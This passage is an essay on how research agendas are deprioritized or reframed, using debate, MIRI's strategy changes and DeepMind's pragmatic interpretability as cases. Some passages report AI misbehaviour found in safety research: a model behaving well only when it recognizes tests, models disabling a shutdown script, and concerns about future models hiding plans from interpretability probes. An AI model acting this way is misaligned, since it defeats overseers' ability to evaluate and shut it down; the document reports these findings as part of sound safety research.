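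By the usual signs, the agenda is doing well. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped weaker language models judge stronger ones more accurately, and large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Theorists were still publishing on debate in November 2026, when *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) appeared with support from a British government research agency and a private foundation, among others. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes a competing approach. It objects that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic, and offers protocols in which a single model proves its answer to the judge. One of these protocols works when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of human judgments were wrong, so it too depends on arguments that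 can tolerate error.

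## Deprioritization: judging that effort is better spent elsewhere

A researcher could accept every theorem about debate and still choose to work on something else. A competing approach might seem to take less effort, or the open problems might take more years to solve than the researcher thinks are left. Neither reason casts doubt on the theorems. Philosophers of science were late to study such choices because they long wrote mostly about which theories to believe and much less about which ones to work on.

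### Acceptance and pursuit

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* gives the example of deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer in a trial. Scientists pursue a theory when they work on it, for instance by stating it more precisely or by deriving and testing its consequences. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) quote the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that pursuing a theory in this sense involves taking no stand on whether it is true, or even probable.

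Laudan needed the distinction to explain how new theories become established. According to *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, Laudan observed that every new research tradition starts out less acceptable than its rivals. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could gain enough support to replace it. He also noted that a scientist can work in two traditions at once, which would be odd if working on a theory meant believing it.

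Some theories are worth pursuing even though everyone knows they are false. The Ising model of magnetism and Schelling's model of how neighborhoods segregate both deliberately distort their subjects, and Duerr and Fischer note that scientists still widely think them worth exploring. Many physicists work on string theory without experimental evidence that would justify accepting it. A theory can also be acceptable but not worth pursuing. The theory of the lever is about as acceptable as a theory can be, but a physicist would have trouble justifying a career spent on it.

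The two judgments can also rest on different kinds of argument. An analogy with an earlier success can be a good reason to spend six months testing a theory, even though it is poor evidence that the theory is true. Two incompatible theories can both be worth pursuing, although it is awkward to accept both.

Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, add that nobody can judge whether something is worth pursuing without saying for whom and for what purpose. In their formula, Y has good reason to pursue X exactly when doing so helps to achieve a set of goals, Z. Y may be one scientist or a whole community, and the answer can differ between them. A field may do well to keep a few people on an unlikely idea even when each researcher individually has something better to do. Z can include practical goals as well as knowledge, but Y must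 actually have those goals. An interpretability team that wants usable safety tools next year and a philosopher who wants to know what concepts are could therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about whether an agenda is worth pursuing.

### Weighing benefits against costs

Laudan judged whether a tradition deserved pursuit by how fast it had been solving problems compared with its rivals. Later accounts mostly draw on the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce, who thought of research as an economic problem. Peirce wrote that there are far more hypotheses than anyone can check, and that checking each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money" that economy should override every other consideration.

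Duerr and Fischer build on this with their virtue-economic account. The benefits of pursuing an idea are the virtues it can reasonably be expected to develop, such as fitting the data, explaining a lot, or cohering with other knowledge. The costs are also idealized and intellectual, and they are higher if the idea is complicated or requires scientists to abandon familiar ways of thinking. A competent judge isn't expected to calculate a total, but compares the candidates' likely virtues and has to weigh them in a way that fits the judge's verdicts on other, clearer cases. Someone who dismisses one agenda for its complexity should be able to explain why an equally complex one deserved support.

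Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, object that this leaves out material costs, such as money and equipment. They also offer a formula, which extends earlier work by the philosopher Rune Nyrup. Scientists who pursue a hypothesis may end up accepting it, rejecting it, or remaining undecided, and each outcome has some value:

expected value = P(accept) × V(accept) + P(reject) × V(reject) + P(undecided) × V(undecided)

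All the probabilities assume that the scientists pursue the hypothesis. The expected cost has the same form. Each outcome has its own cost because a hypothesis may be easy to confirm if true but very hard to rule out if false. The hypothesis is worth pursuing to the extent that its expected value exceeds its expected cost.

An idea that will probably turn out false may still be worth testing, because rejecting it can be very valuable. Duerr and Fischer describe an extreme version of this argument, which physicists made for the Large Hadron Collider. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from its collisions whether or not they found the Higgs boson.

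Under the formula, a new tool can also make an old idea more attractive without adding any evidence for it. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues discuss AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A biologist can use a prediction as a starting hypothesis and determine a structure experimentally much faster. They also warn about "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which a method is so quick and easy to use that scientists overrate the ideas they can study with it.

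### A worked example

A simple score shows what can lower an agenda's priority. The score is the agenda's chance of success times the value of succeeding, divided by the number of researcher-years it needs. If agenda A has a 10% chance of producing something worth 100 units and needs 20 researcher-years, it scores 0.10 × 100 / 20 = 0.5. If agenda B needs the same effort and has a 30% chance of producing something worth 20 units, it scores 0.30 × 20 / 20 = 0.3. A team that can pursue only one of them should choose A.

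Now suppose new software cuts the work B requires to 5 researcher-years. B's score rises to 1.2 and A drops to second place. Nobody has run an experiment on A or found a mistake in its reasoning, and its chance of success is still 10%.

Alternatively, B stays as it was, but the team decides that only results within the next five years will be of any use. If A has just a 2% chance of succeeding by then, it scores 0.1 and again falls behind. There are several other ways for A to lose its lead:

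| Reason for dropping A | What changes | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lower odds | A's chance of success falls to 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Lower value | Success with A would be worth only 50 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Higher cost | A needs 40 researcher-years | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| A better rival | B needs only 5 researcher-years | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Less time | A's chance of success before the deadline is 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

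The reason A lost out determines when the team should reconsider it. The team should do so when the deadline moves if the deadline was the reason, or when B disappoints if A lost because B needs fewer resources. A deadline changes their order only if it is worse for A than for B. If B's chance of finishing in time fell to 0.05, B would score 0.05 and A would still rank higher.

The score leaves out the value of a negative result. Suppose there is a 60% chance that work on A clearly shows the idea is wrong, and that this result is worth 10 units because it saves other people from pursuing the idea. This raises A's expected value from 10 to 16 and its initial score to 0.8. Counting negative results therefore favors agendas that give clear answers over those that can drag on without any.

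Curtis-Trudel and colleagues subtract the effort required from the expected value instead of dividing by it, which can also change the ranking. To subtract, the team has to value a researcher-year in the same units as the results. At 0.1 units per year, A is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and B is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so A stays ahead. At 0.5 units per year, A is worth 0 and B is worth 3.5. The two methods rest on different assumptions about how the team would use the time that B saves. Choosing B over A gives up 4 units of expected value and frees 15 researcher-years, which is worthwhile only if the team can get more than 4 units out of those years.

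Šešelja and colleagues make a similar point about theories competing for a budget. If funding the most promising theory would use up all the money, a research center might do better to turn it down and fund two others, even though one of them looks weaker when judged by itself.

### Whether anyone can make these estimates

Nobody knows the chance that an unfinished research agenda will succeed, so the team had to estimate it. It gave agenda A a 10% chance, which left A scoring 2.4 times lower than the cheaper agenda B. If it had given A a 24% chance, the two would have ranked equally, and experts could easily differ by that much.

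*What Should We Do in Science?*, by the philosopher Jamie Shaw, raises a deeper doubt about judging research in advance, inspired by Paul Feyerabend, a well-known critic of the idea that science has a fixed method. People judge the promise of an idea by the problems they already consider important, the methods they trust, and the theories they expect it to agree with. Galileo's program conflicted with much of what educated people then believed, so a reasonable-looking set of criteria might well have excluded it. Successful research can also change the standards by which people judged it beforehand. On this view, scientists can tell only in retrospect that a line of research was worth pursuing, and any general criteria may be self-defeating.

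Shaw doesn't think this rules out useful criteria everywhere, since the future of some areas of science is fairly predictable. *What Should We Do in Science?* replies more broadly that a funder doesn't have to predict what scientists will discover. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but a funder can estimate whether an expensive experiment is good enough to help answer that question. The essay also points out that the challenge itself assumes science will change radically, and suggests that planners work through several scenarios with different amounts of change.

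This reply works better for fusion than for an agenda that sets out to replace the concepts everybody is using. In the example, the challenge mainly casts doubt on the estimates of A's chance of success and its value. The team can more reliably estimate what B will cost next year. But it can't avoid the uncertain estimates, because even if it declined to assess A's prospects, it would still be choosing what to work on. Feyerabend's argument does support caution about everyone leaving A at once. Šešelja and Straßer recommend continuing to develop alternatives for a related reason, which is that accepted theories sometimes run into crises and scientists then need something to fall back on.

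### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, is one of the oldest organizations working on AI alignment. It has cut back its research twice and published its reasons both times.

In 2017 MIRI began a group of mostly private projects. Nate Soares, then its executive director, said they generally aimed to find a new foundation for AI systems that people could align, without relying on the kind of machine learning that trains a network through many small corrections. By December 2019 the researchers felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had "sufficient hope in it for us to continue focusing our main efforts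 there".

Soares was unsure why it had failed. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and some staff kept trying to rescue the projects. But he wrote that time spent on a rescue "trades off against finding better and more promising alignment plans". He also wrote that "the field of AI alignment is working under a deadline", namely the arrival of AI systems as capable as people across the board, and that MIRI had been moving too slowly to meet it.

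In terms of the worked example, MIRI had lowered its estimate of A's odds, partly because time was short, but it did not yet have B. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* says only that it was looking for approaches with "better odds of resulting in a solution to the alignment problem". Soares and his colleagues remained pessimistic about most of what other groups were doing. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason for the decision. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, above its forecast, and held no formal fundraiser that winter because it already had strong support and its plans were unsettled.

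The second change was larger because it concerned alignment research in general. MIRI announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. In a fall 2023 poll that most of its researchers answered, the median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, had also impressed some staff more than they expected.

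Meanwhile, policy work had come to look more promising. Until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to stop AI development, which seemed obviously difficult to achieve. In 2023, however, the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened one Senate forum by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed".

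These reasons also imply what would justify returning to the research. MIRI had become more pessimistic that alignment research would succeed unless governments gave it more time. A long international halt would provide that time, and MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes such a halt as lasting until the world finds some realistic way forward. But Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that extra time alone would be enough. They thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

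Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change. In a footnote to the update, she wrote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should turn toward technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. She was questioning how MIRI compared its options rather than any claim about alignment itself.

A reader who commented on the update disagreed about the odds, estimating that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop original approaches to the problem. The reader added that many of them shared the same basic concepts, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein made rapid progress by giving that idea up. This example is close to Feyerabend's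 point about Galileo and is a fair objection to treating slow progress as permanent. But people remember the breakthroughs that came, so such examples can't show how often a stuck field stays stuck.

Several readers of the same post by MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the new strategy, but one feared that it would achieve little in politics and discourage people from technical research. That could happen if outsiders mistook MIRI's estimate of what it could do in the available time for a finding that alignment is unsolvable.

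MIRI has continued to prioritize policy and public communication over alignment research. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research but described its focus as informing policymakers and the public. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As of November 2026, MIRI's *Research* page describes alignment research as "a fairly small part of our activities". MIRI now mainly researches technical questions about governance, including how an international agreement to prevent superintelligent AI might work. MIRI's latest posts in autumn 2026 included a memo on Chinese statements about global AI governance and the announcement of AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. These changes don't establish whether the theory behind the 2017 projects was wrong.

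### Disputes about truth that turn on priorities

In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) argues that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is currently best often disagree more directly about which one deserves further work. They may differ on which theory will be better in the future, which data matter most, or how to approach a problem. Lichtenstein supports this with three historical cases, including one from geology.

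In the early 1960s geologists were trying to explain a pattern of magnetic anomalies around ridges on the ocean floor. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, combined the ideas that new crust forms at a ridge and spreads outward, that cooling rock records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, and that this field reverses from time to time. The crust on each side of a ridge should therefore have stripes magnetized in alternating directions. The model's success later became crucial evidence that the continents move.

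Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Laboratory resisted the new model. In 1965 two of them proposed instead that strongly magnetized material had risen through cracks in a sea floor that was not spreading. The Lamont researchers also had what looked like direct evidence against the model. If crust forms at the ridges, rock there should be young, but samples from near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge seemed too old. Lamont scientists had collected many of those samples.

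Harry Hess, who had first proposed sea-floor spreading, concluded that some of these samples had the wrong labels or dates. Duhem's problem always allows this kind of defense, and this time it was partly right, since a piece of basalt first dated at about 30 million years turned out on retesting to be 3 million years old. Other samples of surprising age kept turning up, and geologists eventually had to complicate the theory to fit them, but by then everyone had accepted that continents drift.

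Lichtenstein thinks both sides could have agreed that the old samples were a serious problem for the model as it stood. They differed on whether a model had to explain those samples right away or could do so later. Lamont's researchers prioritized collecting and explaining observations, and distrusted models that relied on several controversial ideas at once. James Heirtzler, one of the two who had proposed the alternative, later recalled that the group "dealt only with theories that could be substantiated heavily with the facts". He said sea-floor spreading had seemed to have little bearing on their daily work, but that he did not mean it was worthless.

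This recollection is weaker evidence than it looks, because Heirtzler had backed the losing model and might have preferred to remember a difference in priorities rather than a mistake about the earth. Lichtenstein allows that the two sides also disagreed about whether sea-floor spreading explained the anomalies, and that this affected what they chose to work on. He claims only that priorities were often the more immediate cause. Even so, a historian who took Lamont's resistance as a judgment that sea-floor spreading was false would be reading too much into it.

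The case of Copernicus is easier to check, because he began working on a sun-centered astronomy before there was a sun-centered system to accept. At that point he had no better system than the traditional earth-centered one. He had decided that further repairs were unlikely to make the old system both simple and accurate, and that he might do better by starting again. After he published, many astronomers admired how he had eliminated the equant, an awkward device in the older calculations. Some of them, including Tycho Brahe, agreed with him about what was good in his theory but drew a different conclusion about what to do next, and tried to adapt his techniques to an earth-centered system.

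Barbara McClintock's research on maize shows that an idea can be neglected even when there is no rival explanation. In the mid-twentieth century she proposed that genetic material could move within chromosomes, and used this to explain patterns of color in maize kernels. Her critics had no better explanation of those patterns, because most geneticists were not studying them. Most geneticists worked on heredity, often in bacteria and viruses, while she wanted to "see one kernel that was different, and make that understandable". A newcomer who saw how few people took up her work could easily have assumed that someone had shown she was wrong.

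### Loss of interest and institutional closure

Deprioritization here means that someone has compared the agenda with other uses of the same effort. Scientists often stop working on a question without making that comparison. Kovaka and Novick (2024), in *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, describe a type of dispute that regularly ends this way. In these disputes, biologists know that several processes can produce the same result and argue about how often each one does. For example, a male bird's extravagant feathers might show females that he has good genes, or females might just happen to like them. After years of argument about which is more common, researchers typically lose interest and leave the question unsettled.

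The same thing seems to be happening in research on how new species form. From the 1940s to the 1960s the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that new animal species almost always form when geography separates two populations, and by 1963 most biologists agreed. Theoretical models then showed that a species could also split without geographic separation, at first only under very narrow conditions and, from the 1980s, under somewhat broader ones. Biologists later used genetic methods to identify actual cases. The debate then shifted to how common such cases are, which is difficult to measure, and by 2012 some biologists predicted that the topic would soon become less popular.

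Kovaka and Novick don't think the effort was wasted. Biologists learned a lot about the conditions that favor each process, even though they never established the frequencies. They also lost some knowledge, because once several explanations are available, scientists can no longer be confident which one applies to a particular species. An explanation that seemed secure in 1963 might need new evidence decades later.

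Loss of interest and reasoned deprioritization overlap here. Some biologists have questioned whether the distinction between the two kinds of speciation is a good one, and others have urged the field to stop classifying individual cases. Those are reasons that someone could answer. A graduate student who avoids the topic because nobody talks about it any more has made no such judgment, and if thousands of students do the same, a question can disappear without anyone deciding that it should. Hasok Chang, whom Šešelja and colleagues cite, makes a similar complaint about chemistry, arguing that scientists sometimes give up on things like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released, without good scientific grounds.

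An organization may also close a team because it needs to save money, a grant has ended, or two departments are merging. The people in charge may have thought carefully about the organization's goals rather than the agenda's prospects. In Šešelja and colleagues' formula, closing the team can be rational for the company because of goals that other researchers don't share. So an outsider who learns only that the team has closed has little reason to change their estimate of A's chance of success. The closure may still affect A's future, since skilled people leave and restarting the project would cost more.

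Outsiders can struggle to tell these cases apart, because companies do not always explain their decisions and researchers may give a scientific reason for a decision that someone else made for financial reasons. MIRI's 2020 decision is clearer than most. Some staff left, but according to its update, they did so because the direction had changed and the new work suited them less.

### Whether deprioritization is just weak refutation

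A skeptic might say that "deprioritized" is a polite word for "weakly refuted", which researchers use to spare their own feelings or those of their colleagues. On this view, people leave an agenda when they expect less from it, presumably because they have less confidence in its claims. They haven't proved the claims false, but they have evidence against them, like someone whose estimate that a claim is true has dropped from 0.5 to 0.26 after a failed test.

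The worked example shows that this can't be right in general. When B came to need fewer resources, the team had good reason to leave A, even though the evidence about A hadn't changed. The skeptic would have to count the resources B needs as evidence against A's claims. Similarly, in the deadline case, A had a 2% chance of success within five years but could still have had a 10% chance of eventual success.

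Evidence against A's claims doesn't have to lead anyone to drop it, either. If a bad result gave the team weak evidence against A and lowered its chance of success from 0.10 to 0.07, A would score 0.35. That is still above B's original 0.3, so the team would have good reason to continue with A.

The skeptic has a stronger case when the odds of success fall. But an agenda's chance of success is the chance that its core claims are true multiplied by the chance that the team succeeds if they are. A's 10% might come from a 50% chance that its claims are true and a 20% chance of success if so. The total falls to 5% if the first figure drops to 25% or the second drops to 10%. Only the first change is a weak refutation. The second may happen because the team has learned that the work is harder than it thought, or that its members aren't very good at this kind of work.

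Soares gave three possible explanations for the failure of MIRI's 2017 projects. Flaws in the theory would count against its core claims, poor execution would not, and the difficulty of the subject need not. He didn't know which explanation was correct, so his loss of hope probably included some loss of confidence in the theory, along with other things he couldn't separate from it. Calling his decision a weak refutation would overstate what he knew.

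Lichtenstein identifies an ambiguity in the word "failure" that helps explain why the skeptic's view is tempting. A failed theory can be one that hasn't worked so far, or one that can't usefully go on, as when a business fails. The first is often evidence for the second, but they are separate judgments. Soares explicitly used "failed" in something like the second sense.

We can check which judgment a team has made by asking what would make it return to the agenda. If B again required 20 researcher-years, a team that had left A because B took less effort should return to A, even without new evidence about A. A team that had cut A's chance to 5% should stay away, because A would still score lower than B. Sometimes the skeptic will be right about a particular team. If a team announces only disappointing results, without mentioning effort, alternatives or time, and only better results would change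 its mind, it has probably lost confidence in the claims and would do better to say so. Other teams give several kinds of reasons, as DeepMind's did for SAEs, and each reason needs its own check.

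## Reframing: changing what the agenda is for

A team can also keep its people and most of its tools but use them for something else. Such reframing can take different forms. Researchers might replace the goal, as when they stop using SAEs to search for a model's true concepts and use them for debugging instead. They might keep the goal but claim less about how far the agenda can go, as debate theorists did when they limited their claim to arguments that tolerate small errors. Or they might change only the name. If a group relabels its reverse-engineering project "model auditing" but runs the same experiments for the same purpose, the change gives nobody a reason to think better or worse of the project.

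An agenda's old name can mislead people as easily as a new one. For example, a group may keep calling its work reverse-engineering long after it has accepted a much less ambitious goal.

### How redefining a problem can end a dispute

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, give an example from the history of the bicycle. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tire in the late 1880s to reduce vibration, which bothered people who rode the new low-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists, who rode machines with a huge front wheel, did not think vibration was a problem. Most engineers considered the tire a monstrosity, and the public found it ugly and funny.

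Then someone fitted air tires to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed at it until it beat every rival. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheeled bicycles a considerable head start against it, and before long every serious racer used air tires.

Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. The sporting cyclists and the public accepted the tire as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible, though nobody had persuaded them that vibration mattered. This outcome wasn't logically necessary. A critic could have replied that speed isn't the most important quality in a bicycle, or that a racetrack is a poor guide to ordinary roads.

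The race was a real test, since the air tire could have lost, but it did not test Dunlop's original claim that the tire reduced vibration. The makers of another bicycle, the "Facile", advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the machine's height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. This was less respectable, because they had changed the bicycle's description without solving any problem, old or new.

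Pinch and Bijker found no close equivalent of the tire story in their scientific case, a dispute in solar physics, though they thought scientists' habit of "moving on" from a problem might be related. They speculated that redefinition works better in technology because several groups with different needs have to accept a product. Interpretability is partly science and partly toolmaking, so it also has several groups to satisfy.

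### Progressive and degenerating changes

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed a way to tell a useful revision of a theory from an excuse. He called a revision progressive if the new theory rules out more possible observations than the old one did and some of its new predictions come true. A revision that only redescribes the same failure, so that the theory now rules out less, is degenerating.

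One of his examples is the chemist William Prout's theory that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5. A defender of Prout could have said that the theory holds for every element except chlorine, which merely records the failure, or that the chlorine in the experiment wasn't pure. The second reply also sounds like an excuse, but it can be tested, because it implies that a new method of purification should separate chlorine into parts with whole-number weights. In the twentieth century, scientists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37.

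In Lakatos's test of a research program, a prediction counts only if it is novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he at first called a prediction novel only if neither a rival program nor conventional wisdom had already supplied it. He also thought that a degenerating program could recover, so his test measures how a program is doing now.

A goal can't be true or false, so the test doesn't apply to it. When researchers replace a goal, the test can still apply to the claims that come with the new one, such as that they can reach it or that reaching it will serve their original purpose.

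### Three questions about a reframing

**Does the new version still rule anything out?** Lakatos discusses the conjecture that, for every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. One response is to restrict the conjecture to solids without hollows or tunnels. That claim is weaker, but a single such solid with a different result would still refute it. Another response is to restrict the conjecture to solids for which the result is 2, but then it is true by definition and no solid could refute it.

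Researchers who reframe an agenda may say that its old goal is unreachable, is unnecessary or would take too many resources. To show that the goal is unreachable, they need evidence or a proof, much as they would for a refutation. To show that it is unnecessary, they need to argue that a less ambitious goal is enough. Saying that it would take too many resources amounts to deprioritizing it.

If success by the new standard would also have satisfied the old one, the researchers have only found a better way to measure what they already wanted. Otherwise, the old question is still open, however well the new work goes. For example, Dunlop's tire could have won every race without reducing the vibration its rider felt.

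### Google DeepMind's move to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, nine months after the announcement about SAEs, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the same DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a much broader change. Over the previous year, the team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Its new goal was to help bring about a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks, and it chose problems its members were unusually well placed to solve.

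The team's main example came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the new Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model was running, a technique called steering, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Lindsey's team did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also have contained something related to misbehavior, so subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%, but they don't think this happened.

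Nanda's team gave several reasons for changing course. One was that models had become far more capable and had begun to show hints of scheming and other worrying behavior that researchers had previously only imagined. Researchers had also become better at training a known problem, such as a hidden goal, into a model and checking whether an investigator could find it. Both developments gave researchers more to test interpretability on than they had a few years earlier.

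The team was also disappointed with ambitious work, its own and other people's. SAEs and similar methods left reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing. The newest models also reason at length and use tools, which most interpretability techniques handle poorly. Some researchers had built models that are easier to understand from the start, but the team saw no sign that this approach would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

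Finally, the team thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce the reconstruction error of SAEs at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. It now recommends starting with a "North Star", a meaningful stepping stone toward AGI going well, such as stopping future models from acting differently under test. Researchers then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. The team warns that even a good proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that is deceiving people strategically.

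Nanda and colleagues say their agenda is no longer just mechanistic interpretability: "We are proposing something broader." They used to require that a project both look inside a model and aim to understand it, but now they include projects that do either.

| | To understand or explain behavior | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Using the model's internal parts** | Mechanistic interpretability | Steering a model so that it stops acting as if under test |
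| **Without using them** | Reading the reasoning that a model writes out | Most ordinary machine learning |

A study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs in the bottom left. In a simulated task, the model learned that it would shut down before it had finished a set of math problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They never had to look inside the network. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

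Nanda and colleagues write that they "can't rule out" ambitious reverse-engineering, the old goal, working with enough time and investment. They ask that it be one bet among several and that the next researcher choose something more practical, not that everyone stop working on it. They anticipate the objection that they are just giving up, answer "Maybe?", and concede that they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering in a strictly technical sense.

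### What the move changed

The team had replaced its goal. A developer could meet the new standard by stopping every future model from noticing tests, yet still not know how any of them worked, as the old standard required. The team's ultimate purpose, helping AGI go well, stayed the same. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues say they had always hoped reverse-engineering would serve that purpose, though in practice they had mostly pursued general understanding. Researchers who valued reverse-engineering only as a means could reasonably see the move as a change of plan, but to anyone who wanted to know how networks think, it would mean abandoning the subject.

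The team used all three kinds of argument against the old goal. It called near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach and unnecessary, and judged that another researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. The case that the goal is out of reach rests mainly on a few years of slow progress. Nanda had sounded more definite before the announcement. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. This is a stronger position than being unable to rule the goal out, but he could hold both views if he thought its chances were small.

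The argument that complete understanding is unnecessary rests on cases like Sonnet 4.5, where partial understanding was enough. These cases are good evidence that interpretability can be useful today, but weaker evidence about future models, which may be better at hiding what they are doing. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* who supported its focus on practical tasks raised this problem. Researchers can sometimes learn a model's secrets by forcing its answer to begin with words like "My secret plan is", but the commenter expected smarter models to learn to look out for this trick.

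The new program is harder to refute. A single project can clearly fail at its proxy task, but the team advises people to "just do what works" and to try another method if the first one fails. In exploratory projects, it even lets them pick the proxy task after seeing the results. Few imaginable results would therefore show that the whole program had failed. One would be evidence against the team's claim that an additional researcher will do more good with the pragmatic approach than with the ambitious one, but nobody can run the experiment needed to test that claim.

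In another footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest why ambitious work has stalled. Networks may have some clear structure that drives their most important behavior, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. This explanation doesn't yet add much by Lakatos's test, because it fits the successes and the failures equally well. It would add more if someone predicted which behaviors had a clear structure before anyone studied them. The team says its decision doesn't depend on this explanation.

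### Whether the field has given up on deep understanding

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that people make important discoveries by asking which work will have the most impact within ten years. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. He extended the criticism to AI safety as a whole, where "everyone sure seems to have given up" on the kind of scientific progress that could solve the problem.

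He later edited the comment to say that this wider charge was not primarily about pragmatic interpretability. He was mainly criticizing work on evaluations, forecasting and policy, much of which he thought could at best help persuade politicians. In a follow-up, he separated work with mainly political effects from attempts to make models safer, and divided the latter into engineering and science. He classed ambitious interpretability as science and pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, but worried that the pragmatic kind might drift toward politics. For example, a method for stopping models from behaving differently when tested could help developers fix them, or it could only produce better evidence for convincing the people in charge.

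Rohin Shah, whom Nanda's team credits with having reached many of its conclusions earlier, defended incremental work, writing that it accounts for the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world". He listed several lines of research, including monitoring models' written reasoning, that could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand. He also argued more generally that if the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, it rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as people do more to improve the situation. In the middle of the curve, many modest improvements should each help noticeably. Ngo put the chance of disaster below 50%, which suggested to Shah that the world was near the middle, so Shah found it odd that Ngo expected so little from engineering.

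Ngo answered that engineering could reduce risk only if people got lucky, and that it could also do harm. Shah agreed that any part of the field might make things worse, and put the chance at 10% or more for almost any group, including the scientific ones. By the end, Ngo thought they had both been arguing against exaggerated versions of each other's views. He had described people who work on smaller problems as having given up, while Shah had taken him to mean that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence.

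This exchange was mostly about how risk falls as people work on it. Very little of the exchange concerned whether anyone can reverse-engineer a neural network, so new results in interpretability would probably not have settled the disagreement.

The team's own main example provides some evidence for Ngo's view of discovery. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Nanda and colleagues report this themselves, and respond that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and is often the first to look inside a new model, so it has more to discover by chance. They agree that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but recommend setting a time limit in advance, often two weeks in their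 own work.

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) objected for a different reason. Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, compared the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when craftsmen made excellent and extremely useful spectacles. Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the Senate that it could pick out distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. Bau thinks AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and that they should use it to ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no application.

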